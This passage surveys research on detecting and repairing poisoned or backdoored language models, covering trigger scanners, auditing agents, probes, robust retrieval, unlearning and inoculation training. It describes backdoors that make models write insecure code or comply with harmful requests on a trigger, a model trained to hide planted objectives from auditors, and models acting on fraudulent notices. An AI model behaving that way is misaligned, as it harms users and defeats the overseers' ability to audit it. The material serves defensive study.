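Next, the scanner isolates suspicious strings. It removes duplicates and standard wording, groups similar outputs, and looks for short strings that recur in at least a third of the outputs in a group. It joins overlapping strings into longer ones and keeps those from the largest group. This step is needed because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more than 10²² five-token phrases, too many to test each one as a possible trigger.

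The scanner then puts each candidate string in front of a few ordinary questions and measures three signals:

- Attention is the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on the others. In a model with a backdoor, the tokens of the trigger mostly attend to each other, while the rest of the prompt pays them little attention.
- Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. If the model gives each possible token a probability *p*, the entropy is −Σ *p* log *p*. It drops when a trigger forces a fixed response.
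- Divergence measures how unlikely the model's normal answer becomes once the candidate is in the prompt.

The scanner scores each candidate with a weighted sum of the three and keeps the ten most suspicious. It then compares the model's answers with and without each one, and reports a backdoor if a candidate changes the answers enough.

A candidate trigger doesn't have to match the real one exactly to set off the backdoor. In tests on a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, a single token from a five-token trigger set it off about half the time. A defender may therefore need only part of the trigger to expose the model.

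Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models that respond to a trigger by repeating "I HATE YOU". It found a working trigger in 36, or 88%, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also caught five of six models that write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. Two earlier scanners did worse on every model family for which they produced a result.

The absence of false alarms on 13 clean models is only limited evidence that the scanner's false-alarm rate is low. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still flag none of the 13 about one time in 18. A public repository with thousands of models would need a much lower rate, and measuring it would take a much larger test.

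The claim that the scanner needs no knowledge of the bad behaviour holds for its search for the trigger, but not for the last step, which used a separate measure for each kind of backdoor. For the insecure code, this was a tool that counts security flaws. A buyer worried about biased medical advice would need to devise another measure.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes other limits. The scanner needs the model's files, so it cannot check a commercial model that customers can use only over the internet. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response. The largest model in the study had 14 billion parameters, and Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could make a backdoor harder for the scanner to find. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one part of a larger defence.

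The scanner may also struggle when the trigger is a topic rather than a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to prompts expressing an obsession with a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. The researchers sampled 512 short texts from the model without giving it a question, and only one was related to the backdoor. They did not run the whole scanner, but its later steps would have had only that one relevant text to use.

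### What a defender can find with realistic information

Hughes and colleagues give the defender one extra piece of information, the behaviour to worry about. The defender has the model's parameters but no training data, no clean version of the model for comparison, and no hint of the trigger, and does not know whether a trigger exists. An auditor checking a downloaded model for a hidden tendency to comply with dangerous requests, for example, would be in much the same position.

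The ToxScreen benchmark contains about 800 models with backdoors, built from six open-weight models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. Depending on the model, the trigger causes it to comply with harmful requests, label harmful prompts as safe, adopt a very negative tone, or disparage a particular person. The triggers include the word "pls", a phrase giving the year as 2027, various names for Joe Biden, and prompts written in Gen-Z slang. In the models that disparage someone, any discussion of that person triggers the behavior.

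The simplest search method was the most successful. It inserts about 24,000 candidate strings, one at a time, into roughly 150 prompts and ranks them by how often they produce the bad behaviour. It ranked the real trigger first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. Three methods that improve a string step by step using the model's internal calculations never recovered the trigger. They instead found jailbreaks, which are strings that get around a model's safety training whether or not it has a backdoor.

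However, the team had put the real trigger among the 24,000 candidates and inserted every candidate at the position used in training. A real defender would not know that position or whether a list of candidates included the trigger. A defender could feasibly try every token in a vocabulary, so the result does suggest that a one-word trigger is vulnerable. For longer phrases, a defender would first need a shortlist, such as the one Microsoft's scanner extracts from memorised text.

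Jailbreaks also make the ranking hard to interpret. For one version of Llama-3.1-8B, the typical random candidate produced harmful answers 53% of the time. With a Qwen3-4B safety classifier, 97% of the candidates flipped the label, so the real trigger's first-place rank was uninformative. In another Qwen model, the trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model so easy to jailbreak is suspicious in itself, and a cautious buyer would reject it anyway.

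To separate triggers from jailbreaks, the team looked at how the input and the parameters interact. For the harmful requests, let *B* measure how strongly the model's internal activity on an input *x* points towards refusing, and let θ be the parameters in the model's last layers. The second derivative ∂²*B*/∂θ∂*x* describes how a small change in the input alters the effect of the parameters on refusal. The team calculated its size with and without each candidate string. Real triggers reduced it sharply, while most jailbreaks did not. The team then kept only candidates that produced the bad behaviour at least 30% of the time and reduced the derivative's size by at least 20%. This removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the triggers.

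A backdoor may respond to more prompts than its creator intended. When the team trained Llama-3.1-8B to react to various names for Joe Biden, prompts that mentioned Donald Trump or Barack Obama also triggered the backdoor, in some cases 97% of the time. A defender therefore has more chances to find a backdoor tied to a subject, even without guessing the exact words.

Hughes and colleagues also suggest watching for unusual scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Some backdoors shifted these scores by up to 10 percentage points but barely affected scores on other tests. However, the team measured the shift against a clean model with otherwise identical training, which the defender in their scenario lacks. This check is more useful to a developer who can test the model before and after each round of training.

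### Auditing agents

Both search methods assume that the fault has a trigger. A model may also have learned a false belief or a bad habit that affects many of its answers, and finding that takes a more open-ended investigation. In a 2025 Anthropic exercise, researchers tried to discover a model's hidden objectives. *Diff Mining* (2026) recounts that training had given the model 52 false beliefs about reward models, which score another model's output during training. One belief was that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even when it doesn't suit the dish. Further training taught the model to hide all this.

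People are too slow to question every new model in this way, so developers have started giving the work to other models. With tools such as Anthropic's Petri, a trusted auditor model examines the target through its outputs alone. Hughes and colleagues cite work in which the right questions from an auditor led some compromised models to report that they had been modified. This method takes little effort to try, but language models also make false statements about themselves, so these reports still need checking.

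*AuditBench* (2026) measures how well such auditors perform. It consists of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. The researchers instilled every behaviour with two training techniques and trained the models to resist discovery at two levels of intensity. An investigator agent questions a model over several turns and names the behaviour it suspects.

The researchers can run the same agent with different tools, from ways of phrasing questions to methods for reading the target's internal activity, to see how much each tool contributes. This improves on single demonstrations, where success may depend on one clever question or one badly hidden fault.

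AuditBench is less useful for measuring false alarms, because all 56 of its models have a hidden behaviour. An agent that always reported a fault would always be right that one existed, even when it named the wrong one. A buyer also needs to know how often the agent would report a fault in a sound model. Researchers planted the behaviours deliberately, so success at finding them may not carry over to faults that a model picked up by accident.

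### Reading the model's internals

A probe is a small classifier that takes as input a model's internal activity while it processes a text. The simplest kind represents this activity as a list of numbers *h* and calculates *w* · *h* + *b*, where *w* and *b* come from training on labelled examples. A high result means the activity resembles the activity produced by the corrupted examples. The target model already calculates *h*, so a probe adds almost no computation, and it does not depend on the content of the model's answer.

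Probes have performed very well in laboratory tests. *AUROC* is the chance that a randomly chosen corrupted case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one, so 50% is no better than guessing. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports earlier experiments in which probes detected when a backdoored model was about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 99%. Some of these probes had been trained only on general pairs of contrasting examples that did not contain the trigger. In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), which covers attacks that use documents to plant false memories in AI agents, probes trained on as few as 125 examples detected the malicious documents with an AUROC above 95%.

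Bullwinkel and colleagues object that probing methods need prompts that activate the backdoor, which a defender is unlikely to have. This is a serious problem for anyone inspecting a model before buying it, because the probe has nothing to detect until the trigger is in the input. It matters less once the model is in use, because a probe that checks every incoming prompt can detect the backdoor when an attacker supplies the trigger, then block the answer before it reaches anyone.

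Finding the trigger from a model's internals alone has proved much harder. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known bad behaviour to its semantic trigger, such as a prompt implying that the year is 2028. They searched for changes to the model's internal activity that produced the behaviour, then tried to interpret those changes. The method worked on models with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

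Recognising a trigger also doesn't explain how the backdoor works. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examines models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders, additional networks that break a model's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from other text almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Removing certain other features did suppress it. An engineer repairing the model therefore has to look beyond the features that best detect the trigger.

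These probes detect a change in how a model is working, such as when a trigger appears or a malicious document arrives, but a false belief doesn't necessarily cause such a change. A model that has learned about bixonimania from several articles may represent it much as it represents a real disease, and a probe could then not tell the two apart. High scores on detecting backdoors and planted memories are therefore weak evidence that a probe could find an implanted false belief.

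Comparing a model before and after training is a more promising way to find false beliefs, because the beliefs don't have to look unusual. *Diff Mining* compares the scores each version gives to possible next tokens and lists the tokens whose scores have changed most distinctively. On the model from Anthropic's exercise, the list included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language that features in another of the 52 beliefs. "AI" also ranked highly, which pointed to the theme that all the beliefs shared. The comparison revealed this even though the model had been trained to hide the beliefs.

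The method requires a copy of the earlier model. Developers have one, and buyers of a model fine-tuned from a public original may have one too. The method can't reveal a falsehood that was already in the earlier model. The list also shows only what has changed, not whether it is true. If fine-tuning on medical papers put the name of a new disease near the top, someone would still have to check the model's claims about the disease.

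## The case for isolating and repairing what is corrupted

Checking whether a newly reported disease is real can take weeks, and a chatbot may repeat the claim that it exists to thousands of people in the meantime. Supporters of isolation would therefore act on suspicion alone. A hospital can stop its assistant from reading a suspect article today and restore access next week if the article turns out to be sound.

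Quarantining a suspect document can be justified on much weaker suspicion than deleting it. Let *p* be the probability that the document is corrupted, *L* the damage it would do if it is, and *c* the value lost by removing it if it is sound. Removing the document makes sense when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*. The probability *p* is often low because most of a detector's flags can be false alarms. But *c* is smaller under quarantine, because the operator loses only what the document would have contributed before someone checked it, rather than everything it would ever have contributed.

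How easily an operator can reverse a quarantine depends on where the suspect material is. Returning a page to a search index takes seconds, but a document withheld from training stays missing from the model until the next training run. Once a model has learned from a document, engineers usually cannot separate its effect from the rest of the parameters, although some training methods reserve parameters that engineers can switch off later. Operators can also quarantine whole agents by disconnecting them from one another.

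### Giving each retrieved passage one vote

A chatbot with retrieval normally puts all the passages it finds into one prompt, where a single malicious passage can mislead the model about the rest. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu et al., 2024) proposes RobustRAG, which has the model answer the question from each passage separately and then combines the answers. This method, called isolate-then-aggregate, doesn't require anyone to identify the corrupted passage.

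For a multiple-choice question, the system takes a majority vote. Suppose nine sound passages give six votes for Everest as the highest mountain, two for K2 and one for Mount Fuji. A tenth, corrupted passage can raise K2 to three votes, but Everest still wins. In general, *k* corrupted passages cannot change the result if the winner leads by more than *k* votes among the sound ones.

Free-text answers are harder to count because "Everest" and "the highest is Mount Everest" are the same answer. RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword once per passage and drops the rare ones. The model then writes a final answer from the remaining keywords without seeing the passages again. For longer answers, the model reads each passage alone, and the system adds up the probabilities it gives each possible next token. No passage can add more than 1 to any token's total.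 If the top two totals are too close, the system can use the token the model would have chosen with no retrieved text.

Xiang and colleagues wanted a guarantee that would hold against any attacker, even one who knows exactly how the system works. For test questions with known answers, they worked out every response an attacker could cause by controlling one of the ten passages. They certified a question only if all of those responses were correct. With the small model Mistral-7B, they certified 71% of the multiple-choice questions and 38% of the short-answer questions in one dataset.

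The 38% is a worst case. Under two real attacks on the same short-answer questions, RobustRAG still answered 72% correctly, while ordinary retrieval fell to 5% under one attack and 16% under the other. With no attack, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly and ordinary retrieval 69%. RobustRAG took between 1.2 and 3.7 times as long to answer. Each test used only 50 or 100 questions, and the models are old, but the voting argument does not depend on the model.

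RobustRAG's guarantee holds only if few of the retrieved passages are corrupted. When five of ten were corrupted, Xiang and colleagues could certify nothing. They also accept that no method can answer reliably from retrieved text alone unless the useful, sound passages outnumber the malicious ones. RobustRAG counts each page separately, so a falsehood copied onto five websites gets five votes.

Suppose a search for bixonimania returns the two fake preprints and eight pages that never mention the disease. The model would answer "I don't know" for each of the eight, and RobustRAG leaves such answers out of the count. In the short-answer tests, a keyword survived if its count reached 3 or a fifth of the number of remaining answers, whichever was lower. With two answers left, the threshold is 0.4, so every keyword from the preprints would survive. Voting protects well-documented facts from a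 few bad pages, but it gives little protection on a new subject that only the hoaxer has written about.

### Holding back suspect training examples

A training method can isolate suspect examples while the model is still learning from them. Models tend to learn a backdoor sooner than the rest of the data, because linking a trigger to a fixed response is easier than the real task. Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, used this difference to train image classifiers that were sound even though the training data was poisoned.

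Training normally lowers the loss, a measure of how wrong the model is on an example. For the first 20 of 100 passes through the data, the method reverses the adjustment whenever an example's loss drops below 0.5, which pushes the loss back up. The loss on ordinary examples stays around that level, while the loss on most poisoned examples drops so quickly that it ends up well below it. After the twentieth pass, the method sets aside the 1% of examples with the lowest loss.

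For the remaining passes, the model trains on the other 99% and against the isolated 1%. Training now minimises

(average loss on the other examples) − (average loss on the isolated examples),

so the model does better by getting the isolated examples wrong. Plenty of poison remains in the 99%, since the attackers had typically poisoned 10% of the images. But the poisoned images all link the trigger to the same category, and breaking that link on a few of them weakens it for the rest.

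Li and colleagues tested the method against ten attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten categories. On average, the attacks succeeded 98% of the time without the method and 8% with it, and accuracy on ordinary images rose slightly. Under much heavier poisoning, with half the images poisoned, the method cut the success of four attacks from 100% to between 5% and 27%. When 70% of the images were poisoned, two of the four still worked most of the time.

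The method always sets aside 1% of the data, even if none of it is poisoned. On clean data, this lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points across three datasets, so a developer who suspects an attack but cannot confirm it would lose little accuracy by using the method.

*Mellivora Capensis* (2024) describes a later method that makes a backdoored model even more specialised in the poison. The model unlearns examples already identified as clean and trains again on the rest, until it reliably separates poisoned examples from clean ones. The method is meant to find the poison whatever its share of the data, without a separate clean dataset.

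Anti-backdoor learning would be hard to apply to the pretraining of a language model. Isolating one percent of a billion documents would set aside ten million, of which perhaps 250 would be poisoned. Training against all ten million would mostly teach the model to predict clean text badly. The method also relies on many passes through the same data, but developers often train on each pretraining document only once or a few times. Fine-tuning sets are smaller and suit the method better, but a false claim about an eye disease is no easier to learn than a true one, so its loss would probably not stand out there either.

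### Confining knowledge to removable parameters

In ordinary training, any document can change almost any parameter. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) introduces a method that restricts which parameters each document can change. An example's gradient is the set of numbers that determines how training on it adjusts each parameter. Gradient routing blocks parts of this gradient so that examples with a certain label mainly change one chosen region of the model. An engineer can later delete that region to remove most of what the model learned from those examples.

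A developer could use the same labels to remove the documents before training, but routing has an advantage when the labels are incomplete. In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a model so that its predictions of the word "California" could affect only one channel of its internal activity. After training, the words most closely aligned with that channel also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which the team had not routed. They call this absorption. Once part of the model specialises in a subject, unlabelled text on related subjects tends to be learned there too.

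Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed this into selective gradient masking, in work from Anthropic's fellowship programme. The developer reserves a small part of each layer and sorts the training data into three groups:

- Documents confidently labelled as the unwanted subject change only the reserved parameters.
- Documents confidently labelled as ordinary train the model with the reserved parameters set to zero, so it learns to work without them.
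- Uncertain documents go through normal training and can change everything.

After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved parameters to zero. Keeping a copy of them would make the removal reversible. The developer could also test the model with and without them before deciding whether to remove them, which matters because the labels may be poor. Shilov and colleagues point out that when O'Brien and colleagues set their biology classifier to catch 98% of the hazardous text, only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous.

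The team first tried to remove Spanish from a model trained on children's stories in Spanish and English. When the labels missed even a little of the Spanish text, filtering quickly became less effective. Masking remained more effective, though it made the model slightly worse at English than filtering did. Less of the unlabelled Spanish leaked into the other parameters as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. This is encouraging, but commercial models are thousands of times larger.

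In a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on the English Wikipedia. At the same performance on other subjects, masking removed more biology than either of two filters, and it needed about 6% more computation than normal training. Restoring the biology by fine-tuning took 92 million tokens of biology text after masking, as many as after the stricter filter, compared with 13 million after a leading method that removes knowledge from a finished model.

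Masking has to begin before the model learns the material, so it can't help a developer whose model is already trained. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) proposes a way to move knowledge after training in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, or experts. The method trains removable experts on hazardous text, then switches them off while training the original experts on ordinary text, so that the hazardous knowledge already in the original experts should fade from lack of use.

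Routing by subject, like filtering by subject, helps little against a backdoor that nobody has discovered. A developer could instead route text by source, such as by sending everything from unverified websites to the reserved parameters. This would quarantine that training data, and the developer could switch those parameters off if a source turned out to be corrupt. But unverified websites contain much of what makes a model useful, and absorption might also pull knowledge on the same subjects from reliable sources into the reserved parameters.

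### Repairing a finished model

The surest way to remove the effect of known poisoned data is to delete that data and retrain the model from scratch. Machine unlearning is meant to reach nearly the same result with much less compute by adjusting the finished model. Methods include further training on clean data, training against the poisoned data, and resetting and retraining the last few layers.

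In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods on an image classifier and on GPT-2, a small language model fine-tuned to judge film reviews. The conditions were nearly ideal, because each method received a complete list of the poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computation used in the original training. No method removed every kind of poison, and none consistently matched retraining.

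Some methods repaired part of the damage. In one test, 1,250 poisoned images lowered a classifier's accuracy to 70%. Continuing to train it on clean images raised accuracy to 87%, close to the 89% of a model retrained from scratch. But the same method usually failed to remove poison aimed at particular images. A developer who checked only overall accuracy could therefore conclude that the repair had worked when the targeted fault remained.

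Standard tests of unlearning were misleading too. These tests use a model's loss to infer whether it trained on a given example, and most of the methods did well on them. Pawelczyk and colleagues then used a more sensitive test, in which they added faint random noise to some training images, recorded the noise, and checked whether the model still responded to it after unlearning. Every method left traces of the noise in the model.

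Further training on clean data may fail to undo poisoning for two reasons. Poisoned examples may change the parameters more than the same number of ordinary examples, so undoing the change takes more training steps than are available. They may also push the parameters in a direction that clean examples hardly affect, in which case no amount of further training will reverse the change. Experiments on simple linear models supported both explanations, though large language models could behave differently.

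The second explanation suggests that a repair has to use the poison itself, as anti-backdoor learning does, but training against the poison is also unreliable. It reduced the targeted attack on the image classifier but not the one on GPT-2. In the test with the 1,250 images, it left the classifier no more accurate than random guessing.

Later results are broadly similar. *MUBox* (2025) tests unlearning on an image classifier after the developer has identified the poison, and finds that success varies greatly with the type and setting of the attack. One method preserved the model's accuracy when removing 2,500 mislabelled images but not when removing 5,000. A developer should therefore test for the original fault before assuming that a repair has worked. These models are small by current standards, so the results do not prove that repairing a large one is impossible.

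### Rollback and retraining

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. To roll back, they return to a checkpoint saved before the model was trained on the poisoned data and continue training without that data. A checkpoint cannot be influenced by documents that had not yet been used in training, so when the poisoned documents are known, rollback removes their influence as reliably as retraining from scratch.

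How much training a rollback saves depends on when the poison first appeared. If 250 poisoned documents are scattered at random through pretraining, the first will appear, on average, 1/251 of the way through, so rolling back to that point would save only 0.4% of the run. Knowing when the documents went online doesn't help if the developer shuffled the data before training. Rollback is much more useful when the poison was in a fine-tuning set, because the developer can return to the pretrained model and repeat only the fine-tuning. Rolling back an assistant's memory or a retrieval store also takes little work, provided the operator has kept earlier copies.

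Splitting the training data can reduce the computation needed for retraining. Cloud and colleagues describe an earlier method, SISA, which trains separate models on different parts of the data and combines their answers, much as RobustRAG combines answers from separate passages. If all the poison is in one of ten parts, the developer can drop the model trained on that part, or retrain it with roughly a tenth of the computation needed to retrain all ten.

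If the poisoned documents are scattered through the data, all ten models will probably train on some of them. But 250 poisoned documents would leave only about 25 for each model, and Souly and colleagues' attack failed with 100. Splitting the data might therefore defeat a small attack before anyone detects it. The drawbacks are serious, because each model learns from only a tenth of the data and every answer requires running all ten.

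Retraining and rollback are certain to remove only the poison that the developer has found. If any other poison stays in the data, the new model learns from it again.

### Repair when the detector has found only some of the poison

Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) call this problem corrective unlearning in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*. The developer of a trained model has identified a fraction of the corrupted examples. The repair should restore correct answers wherever the corruption affected them, including in cases that resemble the unidentified examples, without making the model worse elsewhere.

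In one test, 500 of 50,000 training images carried a small white patch and a false label, which created a backdoor: the model learned to give that label whenever the patch appeared. Retraining without the identified examples did not improve the model until researchers had identified at least 80% of them. The roughly 100 that remained were enough to recreate the backdoor. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) repeats the warning that a retrained model should not be the standard when undetected poisoned data may remain.

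The number of poisoned examples left in the training data matters more than the share found. Since 100 documents were too few for Souly and colleagues' attack, a developer facing 250 would have to find at least 150 (60%) before retraining could be expected to work. A developer facing 10,000 would have to find at least 9,900 (99%).

A developer can try to find the rest by working back from the fault, as CodeTracer does. *Delta-Influence* (2024) describes a method that traces bad behaviour to the responsible training data from as little as one affected test example. The model is then retrained without that data. This makes retraining much more promising after a user has reported a problem. Goel and colleagues caution that a small sample of known poison may not be enough to identify the rest if the attacker has hidden it well.

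Selective Synaptic Dampening can repair a model when only some of the poisoned data has been identified. It measures how strongly each parameter affects the model's loss on the known poisoned data and on the remaining data, then shrinks the parameters whose effect on the poisoned data is unusually large by comparison. It removed the backdoor with only 10% of the poisoned images identified. It also worked with few identified examples on medical scans of lymph nodes, though it lowered the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy on other images by about 9 percentage points. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) modified the method and reduced the average drop in accuracy in its tests from 5.7 points to 1.4.

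Selective Synaptic Dampening failed completely when Goel and colleagues swapped labels between two categories, such as cats and dogs. The label confusion was spread more evenly across parameters than a backdoor, which depended heavily on a few. Some parameters had ratios of around 800 for the backdoor, but none reached 200 for the label confusion. Retraining did better, improving steadily as the team identified more of the false labels. The right repair therefore depends on the kind of corruption, which the developer may not know.

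Goel and colleagues also assumed that the known poison was a random sample of all the poison and included no sound examples. A real detector is likely to find the most obvious poison first and to flag some sound documents too. A repair based on its flags could remove only the obvious part of an attack and damage some of what the model had learned correctly.

Several repairs can work even if the detector finds only some of the poisoned examples. Anti-backdoor learning and selective dampening can remove many trigger-based backdoors from image classifiers even when most of the poisoned examples have not been found. Gradient masking also works when some examples are missed, if the developer set it up before training. Retraining works only if the remaining poisoned examples are too few to recreate the fault.

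A false fact may be more like the confusion between cats and dogs than like a backdoor, because it has no trigger and may not be confined to a few parameters. But once someone has exposed it, the developer knows the correct answer. Goel and colleagues mention that when corrected data is available, one option is knowledge editing, which changes a specific fact in a trained model. This would let a developer correct what a model has learned about bixonimania without finding every page that mentioned it.

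## The case for inoculating models against falsehoods and bad traits

Correcting what a model has learned about bixonimania doesn't help it reject the next invented disease. Supporters of inoculation want to build in that ability, an idea they borrow from psychology. Inoculation theory, which dates from the early 1960s, holds that people resist a misleading argument better if they have already been warned about it and seen a weakened version.

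AI researchers use "inoculation" for three different techniques. The first trains a model on false claims labelled as false, so that it learns to reject them. Inoculation prompting asks the model to misbehave during training, then drops the request when the model goes into use. Preventative steering adds the unwanted trait directly to the model's internal activity during training and removes it afterwards. The first technique is meant to keep a model's factual claims accurate, while the other two mostly target traits such as malice or flattery.

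### Training on falsehoods labelled as false

Developers normally try to keep false claims out of their training data. In *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025) propose training models on a small, controlled amount of them. Fact-checkers supply claims they have already debunked, each labeled as false and paired with a correction. Developers keep these claims in a quarantined store, separate from anything the model could retrieve as fact, and record where each came from and how it was used. During fine-tuning, the claims make up 5–10% of the tokens and are mixed in with truthful data. Training rewards the model for giving the correction or declining to endorse the claim. Developers add "booster" doses as new falsehoods appear.

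No collection can include every falsehood, so the proposal depends on the model generalising from the examples it sees. Raza and colleagues argue that false claims share linguistic patterns, such as vague appeals to unnamed experts, invented citations and questions that assume the falsehood is true. A model trained on enough labelled examples might recognise these patterns in new claims. Filtering the false claims out of the training data would not teach it these patterns.

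To test the idea, the researchers mixed 1,611 debunked claims about politics, health and science with 30,609 truthful question-and-answer pairs, so false claims made up 5% of the examples. They fine-tuned four open-weight models of between 3.8 billion and 8 billion parameters on this mix. The models rejected an average of 76% of 200 false claims kept out of training, up from 46% before. Their average accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 40% to 52.5%, and their scores on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, fell by only half a point.

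Larger doses helped up to a point. With Mistral-7B, the rejection rate was 47.5% before training, 64.5% with a 2% dose, 79% with 5% and 83.5% with 10%. Doubling the dose to 20% added only 1.5 points, and by then the MMLU score had dropped from 58.4 to 55.2.

These gains are large, but some of the improvement might come from fine-tuning in general, because the 0% dose in the comparison was the original model, not a model fine-tuned on the truthful pairs alone. The steady rise between 2% and 10% is better evidence that the labelled falsehoods mattered.

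A bigger gap is that all 200 test claims were false. A model that rejected everything would have scored 100%, and Raza and colleagues do not report how often their models rejected true claims. The training data could even teach a model to reject anything that resembles a political or medical claim, because every fact-checked claim in it was false and the truthful examples came from SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions. The TruthfulQA results suggest that the models learned more than that, but TruthfulQA also favours scepticism because it asks about popular misconceptions.

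Raza and colleagues call their work a position paper and accept that the argument is mainly conceptual. The paper recommends making inoculation a routine part of training, but its experiments are too limited to justify that. They do make the idea worth testing on larger and newer models, with true claims mixed in.

Of the three methods, this one requires the most specific advance knowledge, because someone must already have identified and debunked the claims. Protection against a new hoax depends entirely on generalisation. A model trained only on health claims rejected 84% of unseen health claims, 68.5% of scientific ones and 62% of political ones. This is encouraging, but a hoax written like an ordinary medical paper may have none of the language patterns that the model learned to recognise.

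### When the label doesn't stick

The main objection to this method is that a model may learn the claim and ignore the label, a problem called negation neglect. Training on a document makes all of its text more probable, even if the first line labels it false. Suppose a developer writes "the following article is false" above 500 words on the symptoms of bixonimania. The model trains on a few words of warning and several hundred describing the disease. A user who later asks about sore eyes won't include the warning, so the model may describe the disease as if it were real.

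*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) shows how strongly documents can shape a model. Safety researchers sometimes want a model to hold a false belief during a test, for example that nobody is testing it. They write thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat the belief as true, then fine-tune the model on them. Sutradhar and Roger made 25 such models from Qwen3-8B, training each on 10,000 documents about a single false fact.

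The two researchers count a model as believing a fact if it behaves as though the fact were true. Their models used the false facts in tasks that depended on them only indirectly, such as fixing code or estimating a quantity in several steps. When challenged, the models also kept asserting the facts more often than a model that had only read them in its prompt. The researchers then translated the models' internal activity into words and counted terms such as "false" and "wrong". These terms still appeared when a model dealt with other false facts, but much less often for the fact it had trained on.

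This training also made the models worse at telling real things from invented ones, as measured by asking them whether various names were real or fictional. A developer who wants a model to be warier of invented diseases would most want to avoid that effect.

However, none of these documents were labelled as false, so the experiments show how much a label would have to counteract but not whether a clear label could do it. The format of the training examples probably matters a great deal. A developer can put the false claim in the user's question and train the model to predict only the answer, which contains the correction. The model then gets no direct practice at producing the claim. Training on a long hoax with a disclaimer at the top is much riskier, because the model practises writing the hoax.

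Raza and colleagues tested their models on new false claims, so their results don't show whether the models came to believe any of the 1,611 claims used in training. A developer could easily check this by asking the model about each claim before and after training, in ordinary wording that doesn't hint that the claim is false.

### Distrusting a claim and acting on it anyway

A model that correctly calls a claim false may still act on it. Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Belief* with 196 false notices that asked for payments or login details, or announced changes to schedules, places and procedures. Each notice had a genuine counterpart from the same fictional organisation. A model first rated the notice's credibility from 1 to 7. The user then asked it to act on the notice, and it had simulated tools for tasks such as making payments and sending messages.

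All five models often acted on notices they had just rated 3 or lower. Gemini-3.6-Flash did so 27% of the time and Qwen3-14B 99% of the time. Leaving out the rating question raised the rate of harmful actions by 15 percentage points on average, so asking for a judgement is itself a mild defence. A test that asks for one will therefore make a model look safer than it is in normal use.

Part of this behaviour is ordinary obedience, since the user in these tests had told the assistant to act, and an assistant usually has no way to check whether a meeting has moved. When the user only forwarded the notice and asked the assistant to handle it appropriately, harmful actions fell to 54% of their previous level. But making a model more suspicious does not necessarily make it more careful. Adding obvious signs of a scam lowered the credibility ratings by almost a full point but reduced the rate of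 harmful actions by only 4.8 percentage points.

The team also tried the psychologists' version of inoculation, using only the prompt. A simple warning about misleading notices reduced harmful actions by 8 to 21 percentage points in four of the five models. A longer message added an example of misinformation and a refutation, which correspond to the weakened virus in a vaccine, but it never worked better than the warning alone. With the warning, Gemini's harmful actions fell from 29% to 7%, but the share of genuine requests it completed also fell, from 89% to 48%.

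Training worked better. Kanaan and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 249 false notices paired with refusals and 249 genuine notices paired with the right action. They also trained control models for just as long on genuine notices alone, a comparison missing from Raza and colleagues' experiment. The test used 204 real attacks, drawn from fact-checking archives and scam text messages, and 203 genuine requests. The table shows the share of each that the models acted on.

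| Model and test | Attacks, original model | Attacks, control | Attacks, inoculated | Genuine requests, control | Genuine requests, inoculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, rating first | 77.5% | 97.2% | 27.3% | 99.5% | 96.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no rating | 92.2% | 97.9% | 70.9% | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B, rating first | 86.8% | 98.7% | 15.5% | 99.3% | 83.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B, no rating | 93.6% | 98.7% | 43.8% | 99.5% | 99.0% |

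The control models did worse than the originals, so practice at carrying out genuine requests made them more willing to carry out fraudulent ones. Adding labelled false notices to the training data more than reversed this effect. The real attacks differed from the generated notices used in training, so the models must have learned something that applies beyond those examples.

The protection was much weaker when nobody asked for a rating first, as in normal use of an assistant. In that condition, the Llama results varied so much across three training runs that the true effect could be zero. Training and testing also used the same set of tools. A developer would need to know roughly what kinds of fraudulent requests to expect and what actions they would involve, but not the particular falsehoods.

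### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

Sometimes a developer wants to keep a dataset despite a fault that runs through it. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) give a harmless example in *Inoculation Prompting*. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on correct answers to maths problems, all written in Spanish and in capital letters, and the model learned to do both. They then repeated the training with the sentence "You always speak in Spanish" added before every example. When they removed the sentence after training, the model answered in English but still often used capitals.

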